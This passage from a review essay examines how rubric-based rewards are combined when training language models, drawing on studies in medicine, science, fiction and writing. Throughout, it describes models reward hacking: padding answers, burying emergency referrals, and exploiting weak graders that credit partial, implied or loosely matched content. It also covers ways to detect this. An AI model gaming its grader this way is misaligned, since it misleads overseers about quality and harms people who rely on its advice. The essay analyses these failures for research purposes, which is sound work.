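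The criteria helped even though the judge gave only one score. In a separate test on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric scored 23.9%, while one whose judge had the rubric scored 35.9%. Labeling the criteria by importance seemed to matter little, since a model trained without the labels scored 38.8% and one trained with them scored 37.2%.

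GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the HealthBench answers behind these results, so a model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o mini overrates would look better than it was. HealthBench scores are also weighted sums of criteria, so a response can score well while missing the most important one.

### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the most detailed test so far of what a weighted sum does in training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each and measured the results on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on each question's detailed criteria, the kind used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral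 clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both, and a different model supplied the training rewards.

The table gives the results for the model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with new weights, critical criteria counted triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
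| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group counting only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge with the same list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the researchers' own method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the model had improved. Neither shorter answers nor better weights solved the problem.

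The researchers' explanation is that a weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and it is very easy for the model to produce. The answers of the model trained on the sum grew to about four times their original length. When the prompt was "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral must not be buried in verbose text. The ProRubric model wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

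The researchers also found a way to spot the problem before training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, changed one thing in each, and recalculated the reward on a scale of 100. Paraphrasing an answer raised the weighted sum by about 1 point, a rough measure of the noise. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference (+0.3). An answer that drops the key decision and adds a few medical terms would therefore score higher than the original. Anyone planning to train on a philosophy rubric could run the same check, for instance by adding the name of a famous objection to an essay or deleting the premise its argument depends on.

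### What grouping the criteria changes

ProRubric uses a language model once, before training, to sort each list into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out emergencies, ordering tests and deciding what happens next. The model then rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives credit for a group only if the response meets the whole description. Each description ends with a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains.

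Grouping changes which improvements pay. Suppose a group has three criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the model has a 50% chance of meeting the first and a 20% chance of meeting the second. Under a weighted sum, learning to meet the third adds 1 to the expected credit. Under the conjunctive rule it adds 3 × .5 × .2, or only .3, because the group will usually fail anyway. If the model already had a 90% chance of meeting each of the other two, the third criterion would add 3 × .9 × .9, or 2.4. The model gains most from completing a group and little from scattered fragments. (The calculation assumes that the chances are independent.)

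The version that kept the original wording of the criteria and only grouped them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the sum. One overall score from a judge who read the whole list recovered 10.7 points and ProRubric recovered 10.8, so the medical results give little reason to prefer the more complicated method. ProRubric also worked about as well when the judge could give partial credit for a group, and the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing credit is better. None of the rules that did well scored every criterion separately and added the results.

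Making one group too large has drawbacks. When the researchers merged everything into a single pass-or-fail description, appropriateness stayed the same, but coverage was lower (33.5) and about two-thirds of the groups of responses got identical rewards.

ProRubric's appropriateness of 36.8 was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers see this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the detailed criteria. ProRubric also adds up the credit for its groups, so extra material still raises the score, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Another method in the same study avoided the trade-off in medicine. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate responses released with the rubrics, each chosen from six candidates for its high rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, with coverage about equal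 to ProRubric's. Although this training lowered scores on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science, the result suggests that the criteria were good enough to identify sound answers, and that the harm came from letting a model search for responses with a high total.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave all these scores, not physicians. It agreed with physicians on the held-out criteria nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (.62 against .65, where 1 is perfect agreement). A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order. It put both the plain grouping and the single overall score slightly ahead of ProRubric.

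### Why writing came out differently

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, dialogue and writing, scoring appropriateness on four general criteria, such as whether the response deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. They also showed two judges pairs of answers without any criteria and asked which was better overall. The last two columns give the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum.

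| Domain | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | DeepSeek preferred untrained | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained model. Appropriateness also rose, though less than with ProRubric. The weighted sum is therefore not harmful on every kind of task.

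Part of the difference may lie in the criteria. A model could meet many of the medical criteria by naming something, and naming an item added 7.3 points there but only 1.3 in writing, which was within the margin of error. This can't be the whole explanation, because appropriateness also fell in science, where naming didn't help either and a criterion might require the model to derive a quantity. The science answers got longer because relevant but unrequested material also earned reward, as it did in writing. The researchers leave the question open but suggest that writing models may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

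The writing results are the closest to essays, but the benchmarks cover general and creative writing, and a poem has no premises that must support a conclusion. A rubric for philosophy could behave like the writing rubrics or the medical lists. An essay can satisfy "mentions an objection" just by naming one, as with the medical lists, but it can't satisfy "the reply removes the objection" that way. The criteria for philosophical arguments also depend on one another, which makes simply adding the scores riskier.

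ProRubric's rewriting mattered most in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the single overall score and the plain grouping recovered at most 3.2. The researchers suggest that holding a list of demanding derivations in mind at once overburdens a judge. If so, an overall score may work less well for a list of exacting questions about an argument's steps than it did in medicine.

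*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, changed only the weighting and grouping, and found no consistent gain. With one judge, the unweighted average was the most accurate rule, and with another, weights added only 0.27 percentage points. These results may not conflict with the findings above, because the study evaluated responses and did not train a model on the scores. Responses like essay A may be rare in an ordinary collection, so the rule for combining scores would hardly matter there. Training on a sum makes such responses more common, because the model tries many responses and repeats those that score well.

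### Equal weights with unequal influence

Even when a developer gives every criterion the same weight, some will count more than others. Many training setups score each criterion by how confident the judge is that the response meets it, rather than with a plain yes or no. Suppose the judge's average score for clarity is .9 for clear essays and .1 for unclear ones, but its average score for the argument is .6 when the argument works and .4 when it fails. Clarity then moves the reward by .8 and the argument by only .2, so clarity has four times the influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the gap between a criterion's two averages its *reward gain*.

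Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap made the rankings less accurate, even though they used the correct answers for each criterion, which a developer would not normally have. With one judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling a small gap also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better. They estimated this limit from the scores in the current group. Of the methods they compared, this one ranked responses most accurately and gave the best result on a writing benchmark.

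This improves the sum but still assumes that scores should be added together. Fan and colleagues count a ranking as correct if it puts the response that meets more criteria first, so an essay that passes on everything except the argument should rank above one that passes only on accuracy and the argument.

### Gates and prerequisites

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on models that answer questions about images. They used a gate so that a strong performance on extra criteria could not offset a failure on an essential one. Their reward is a weighted sum multiplied by 1 or 0. The multiplier is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion, only partly meets two or more of them, or has a fault such as endless repetition. If the argument were the essential criterion, essay A would get a reward of 0.

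Their best model averaged 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for the same model trained only on whether its final answers were correct and 73.5 before training. The gate was one of several changes, so this is weak evidence that the gate helped. The method assumes that someone can say in advance which criteria are essential for each prompt, and that once a response meets those, a high score on one of the other criteria can make up for a low score on another.

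*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with criteria that make sense only if another criterion is met. For example, an essay shouldn't get credit for a convincing reply to an objection if it has misstated the objection. A weighted sum would give the credit anyway, and a strict gate would remove all of it even if the judge only slightly doubted that the objection was stated correctly. The paper's method treats each verdict as a probability and gives the reply less credit the more doubtful the judge is about the objection. It improved on the weighted sum by up to 15.5% in relative terms on medical, legal and writing benchmarks, and also did better than strict gating.

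This fits philosophical writing better than a single gate, because it can represent several dependencies in the same essay. However, someone has to mark which criteria depend on which, and a wrong link would withhold credit that the essay deserved. Strength and centrality would also be hard to link this way, because each determines how much the other matters.

### Treating criteria like questions in a test

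Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. Their reward is an estimate of a single underlying quality, and each verdict is evidence about it, much as answers on a mathematics test are evidence of ability. Each criterion has a *difficulty*, b, and a *discrimination*, a, which is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The probability that a response of quality z meets the criterion is

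P = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when z = b. The method finds the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, starting from the assumption that most responses are near the average. A small network estimates the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the criterion and updates them as training goes on.

With a pass mark of 3, essays A and D each pass three criteria and fail one, so a sum of passes treats them as equal. Suppose clarity, accuracy and organization are easy (b = −1), the argument is hard (b = 1), all four discriminate equally (a = 1), and quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method then estimates quality at .24 for A and .17 for D. A ranks higher even though its argument failed, because a good essay is more likely to fail a hard criterion than an easy one. If the argument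 has a discrimination of 2, the estimates become .28 for A and .67 for D, so D ranks higher. The method ranks these essays correctly only if the argument verdict separates good essays from bad better than the other verdicts do.

Averaged over four datasets in medicine, science and other fields, one model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this reward than when trained on the weighted sum. For two other models, the difference was close to zero (−0.2 and +0.1). Yazdani and colleagues trained each model only once with each reward, so even the larger gain may be partly luck. The trained models also wrote shorter responses. But the share of criteria met measures coverage, and in the medical experiment above, coverage rose while the advice got worse.

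The method assumes that the chance of meeting each criterion rises with the same underlying quality and that, once that quality is known, one verdict gives no further information about another. Yazdani and colleagues checked the second assumption and found that the estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the rest came from similarly worded criteria. Their check can't detect a halo effect that affects every criterion, because the grader's general impression would be included in the estimated quality.

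The first assumption is harder to accept for philosophy. A writer can make an essay clearer by leaving out qualifications that its argument depends on, which would make the essay more likely to pass on clarity but less likely to pass on the argument. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric with explicit trade-offs might need several measures of quality instead of one, and a developer would then have to decide again how to combine them.

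## What happens to a model trained on separate criteria?

A model trained on separate criteria usually gets better at meeting them, but its writing as a whole can get worse. It may learn to write things that its grader wrongly accepts, or it may satisfy the criteria while neglecting qualities they omit. Models also learn to exploit rewards for overall quality, and the evidence does not show that either kind of reward is safer in general. The best argument for separate criteria is that they give the model more precise feedback on what to improve. In the one experiment that tested this on creative writing, though, comparing the model's responses with one another helped more than introducing the criteria one at a time.

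### What a verdict on one criterion reveals

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, make this argument with a simple model of a judge who picks the better of two pieces of writing. If the judge considers only one criterion, the probability of each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

P = σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here Δ is the gap in quality on that criterion, and β is the judge's sensitivity to a gap. In an overall verdict, the criterion has only a weight, w, and the weighted gaps on all the other criteria, Z, come in as well:

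P = σ(β(wΔ + Z)).

Essays A and B from the comparison of scoring rules had equal totals, although A got 1 for its argument and B got 5. With four criteria of equal weight and β = 1, a judge who considers only the argument prefers B 98% of the time. A judge who gives an overall verdict picks B half the time, because B's lead on the argument (wΔ = 1) cancels its combined deficit on the other criteria (Z = −1).

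Motwani and colleagues measure the difference with Fisher information, which is roughly how much one verdict narrows down the size of the gap. For a choice between two options it equals (P′)² / (P(1 − P)), where P′ is how fast the probability changes as the gap grows. An overall verdict multiplies the gap by w, which also multiplies P′ by w. When both kinds of verdict are close to a coin toss, an overall verdict therefore carries w² times as much information about the criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone. With four equally weighted criteria that is 1/16, and with 13 it is 1/169.

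These ratios don't account for the number of verdicts, and judging four criteria takes four. Four overall verdicts carry a quarter as much information about the argument as a single verdict on the argument. If the aim is only to find out which essay has the higher weighted average, the same formula implies that four overall verdicts are as informative as one verdict on each of the four criteria. For the same number of verdicts, then, separate criteria help the model learn where the essays differ but don't improve its ranking of them. The ratios also apply only when the essays are close. When the gap is as large as the one between A and B, the verdict on the argument is so predictable that it reveals little about the gap's exact size, though it still favors the right essay.

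The argument for separate criteria assumes that a judge scoring one criterion ignores the others, and halo effects weaken that assumption. If clear prose makes the judge more generous about the reasoning, the score for reasoning will partly reflect the prose.

The advantage also shrinks if a developer adds up the criterion verdicts, because the total doesn't show which criterion earned the reward. Motwani and colleagues deal with this by introducing the criteria gradually and giving the newest one the most weight.

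### Training on short stories

Motwani and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model wrote eight stories for each short-fiction prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion was the share of the other stories that it beat. Training began with a single criterion, whether the story did what the prompt asked. Every 100 training steps the researchers added another, such as plot coherence or emotional effect, until there were 13. The newest criterion had half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half.

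Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This shows that the training worked, but not whether splitting the reward was the reason. The runs in the table separate the effects of two changes, replacing scores with comparisons and replacing the whole rubric with gradual criteria. The table gives each run's win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-5.2.

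| Reward used in training | Win rate, FictionBench | Win rate, Creative Writing Bench | Score, LechMazur benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Comparisons, whole rubric from the start | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Comparing stories instead of scoring them raised the FictionBench win rate by 12 to 18 points. Phasing in the criteria raised it by about 4 points when the judge compared stories, but did not help when the judge scored them. On the LechMazur benchmark, comparing stories on the whole rubric worked best. Weighting all the active criteria equally, instead of favoring the newest, lowered results by only two or three points on the first two benchmarks. These results therefore support concentrating on one criterion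 at a time less strongly than the theory does.

The order of the criteria may also matter. Motwani and colleagues tried three random orders and concluded that performance stayed strong. Win rates ranged from 74% to 81% on FictionBench, but from 51% to 72% on Creative Writing Bench.

The pattern reversed in a second experiment, on medical conversations. Adding criteria gradually, with ordinary scores, improved the model's HealthBench score by 13.4%, compared with 8.3% for the whole rubric. Switching to comparisons raised the gain only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects and give it a meaningful score, but there is no fixed scale for how clear a story's plot is.

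### Why relative scores resist gaming

As in comparative judgment of essays, the judge only has to rank the responses. The average win rate in every group is one half, whatever the group's quality, so the model can't raise the average reward over time, as it can with a score from 1 to 10. The reward also never reaches a ceiling at which all eight responses get full marks and the model stops learning.

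A win rate only compares a response with others from the same model, so if all eight essays about compulsory voting answered the objection badly, the least bad answer would still earn the top reward. Comparing essays also doesn't remove the judge's biases, so a judge that favors ornate prose will prefer the more ornate of two essays. The method also takes a lot of computation, because eight responses make 28 pairs, or 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are active.

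Motwani and colleagues also trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, so they added a new criterion every 100 steps. Splitting the reward therefore does not prevent reward hacking, and training on one narrow criterion can quickly lower overall quality if no other criteria balance it.

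The amount a model can improve by training on a judge's choices can be estimated by multiplying how much its responses differ in quality by how much better than chance the judge is at picking the better one. Suppose two essays on the same prompt differ by .2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time. Choosing the judge's favorite instead of choosing at random then improves quality by .2 × (.7 − .5) = .04 on average. The gain disappears if the essays become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the model starts writing in a style that makes the judge prefer the worse essay more than half the time, the gain turns negative and further training lowers quality.

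### When the grader gives credit it shouldn't

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model earns credit that a better grader would refuse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted list of criteria. The reward was the usual weighted sum of a grader's yes/no verdicts. They ran the experiment with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and with a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak grader agreed with a panel of better models on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, and the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

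The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each criterion by its importance in the rubric. With the weak grader, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

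Some of the rise in wrong credits could have happened without gaming. Once a model stops improving, new credits come mostly from the grader's inconsistency, and many of those will be mistakes. But the weak grader's rewards kept climbing while the panel's scores leveled off, which inconsistency alone would not produce. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain. Larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrong credits in medicine.

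The panel can also be wrong. In a separate check against pass/fail verdicts from medical and science experts, its members had a macro-F1 of about .80, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is within the range of agreement between human experts on similar material.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and classify 53,447 wrong credits, which fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply them to the compulsory-voting essay:

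- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36%). The criterion asks whether the essay states the freedom objection and answers it. The essay only states it, and the grader gives credit anyway.
- *Treating something implied as stated* (35%). The criterion asks the writer to explain why taxes are a fair comparison. The essay never does, but the grader supplies the explanation itself.
- *Imprecise matching* (29%). The criterion asks whether the essay distinguishes a justified restriction from no restriction at all. The essay discusses freedom in general, and the grader accepts that as close enough.

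The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. The mix also hardly changed during training, so the model seems to have produced more of the errors its grader already made rather than new kinds.

Few developers can afford to have three leading models check every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They collect the model's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The smaller the difference, the more the model has absorbed the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of .91 to .97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak grader's own reward was highest at or near the end of training,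 so it could not serve as a warning.

### An accurate grader with an incomplete list

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained using the strong medical grader. When the panel judged answers by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

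| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| **Overall** | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Overall quality also fell in the other three main runs, by much more with the weak grader than with the strong one. Even in the best case, science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without the rubric.

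Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what rubrics usually contain. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong, because there are far too many.

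Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of false claims was not higher, which suggests that the model mostly added errors by saying more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. However, their explanation fits the results on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria have 22.5% of the weight and the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

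The judges "without the rubric" were still told to rate completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score, and to mark down a long list with several errors. That makes it less surprising that they disliked the longer answers. The comparison is between detailed criteria for each question and a few general criteria followed by a judgment of the whole answer, much like the trait-informed scoring that Haswell and Elliot describe.

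### Models game overall scores too

Mahmoud and colleagues did not train any model on an overall reward, so their results can't show that doing so would have worked better. In the medical experiment with ProRubric, training on a single overall score harmed the advice less than training on the weighted sum, but the advice was still worse than the untrained model's.

Motwani and colleagues give a clearer example from fiction. In one run, the judge gave each story a single score based on the whole rubric, so the score was not purely an impression. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. The stories became more repetitive, with a repetition score of 13.6, compared with 11.5 for the original model and 7.5 for the model trained on gradual comparisons. In a few stories, the model inserted stray symbols or foreign words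 mid-sentence.

Length and style are the obvious weak points of a judge that gives one score. Motwani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues on the link between reward and length in models trained on human preferences. Designers of writing tests try to keep judges from favoring length. FictionBench's designers tell judges that longer, overcomplicated stories are not necessarily better, and Creative Writing Bench's designers cut stories to 4,000 characters before comparing them. For philosophical arguments, the nearest evidence is that the untrained judge overrated bad critiques by language models. Training a model against that judge would have put little pressure on it to improve its reasoning.

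Separate criteria make gaming easier to find. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify which verdicts were wrong and why, because the training grader had to give a verdict on every criterion. With one overall score, they could have seen that it was too high but not which part of the answer had inflated it.

### Replacing criteria that no longer help

Once every response in a group gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer affects training. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria during training. GPT-5.4 looks at the model's current responses, finds differences in quality that the remaining criteria miss, and writes new criteria to measure them. The grader then scores the same responses on the new criteria and keeps their other scores. If every response scores low on a criterion, that criterion stays, since the model may still learn to meet it.

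Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts and tested it on 596 new requests. The original model averaged 63.7 out of 100, and training on a fixed list of criteria for each request raised this to 72.0. Replacing exhausted criteria raised it further, to 74.0 when the new criteria rewarded a desired quality and to 75.8 when they penalized a flaw in the current scripts. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' suspicion that rubrics put too little emphasis on faults. Two earlier methods for renewing criteria, which Tian and colleagues adapted to the same task, scored 70.4 and 71.6, slightly below the fixed lists, so changing the criteria is not enough by itself. Tian and colleagues think the earlier methods can discard criteria that are still useful.

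GPT-5.4 wrote both the starting rubrics and their replacements and also graded the final scripts, so its biases may have inflated the gains. However, people who compared scripts without knowing which model had written them also favored the method. Tian and colleagues also report improvements over fixed rubrics on two broader text-generation benchmarks.

The method relies on the grader to detect when the model has mastered a criterion. If a weak grader wrongly marks all eight essays as answering the freedom objection, that criterion becomes eligible for replacement just when the model has learned to fool the grader, and once it is replaced, nothing rewards a real answer.

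### Giving the writer the criteria

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from each writing request before training and keeps them fixed. A language model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges those that overlap to leave five to eight so that no quality counts twice, and describes several score levels for each. The levels for argument quality might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the writer explains the connection.

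The writing model sees the criteria before it writes, both in training and in use. It first learns to imitate the best of five sample responses to each request, then trains on the sum of its criterion scores. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on WritingBench, a test of 1,000 requests with scores from 0 to 1.

| Training | All requests | Academic and engineering writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | .681 | .69 |
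| Imitation without criteria | .725 | .77 |
| Imitation, criteria written in one step | .719 | .78 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | .766 | .74 |
| Imitation, mined criteria | .816 | .85 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | .863 | .87 |

Reinforcement learning raised the overall score by .047 with either kind of criteria, which was about a quarter of the total gain with the mined ones. The larger gain came earlier, from imitating good examples with well-made criteria in view. With the hastily written criteria, reinforcement learning lowered the score on academic writing. Four human experts also rated the final model well above the original (.708 compared with .546).

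Some of the improvement may come from showing the writer what the grader will look for. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the untrained model scored .75 with the panel when its prompt contained the rubric, while the model trained with the weak grader never scored above .38 without it. On a separate test of long texts, Zhao and colleagues' smaller model wrote about a fifth more words after training, whereas the word count tripled in the medical experiment. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on a single overall score, so we can't tell from their study whether the separate scores were necessary.

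### Which results might apply to philosophy

None of these experiments compared separate criteria with an overall reward on philosophical or argumentative essays. The academic requests in WritingBench probably come closest, but academic writing can earn high marks without defending a disputed thesis.

The grader errors are the finding most likely to carry over to philosophy essays. Philosophical criteria often combine more than one requirement, such as stating an objection fairly and then answering it. Arguments also leave much unstated, so a grader that fills in missing steps will reward the gaps that a philosophy teacher wants students to notice. Even human raters of philosophical critiques sometimes disagreed widely about their strength, so a panel of models would be a less reliable check in philosophy than in medicine.

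The tripling in length depends more on the rubric. It is likely to recur if the criteria reward an essay for mentioning an objection, defining its terms or discussing a famous author. It is less likely if they reward a reply for defeating the objection, because extra material does not help with that. Penalizing faults, as Tian and colleagues did, seems promising for philosophy, since teachers can often point to a specific mistake more easily than describe everything a good argument needs.

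Comparison should also suit philosophical essays, if Motwani and colleagues are right that it helps most when a criterion has no natural scale. Their argument about information applies less easily to these essays, because it assumes that each criterion contributes separately to the whole, and an objection's strength and centrality do not. A separate verdict on strength could identify exactly what to improve and still lead the model to write stronger objections to claims that hardly matter.
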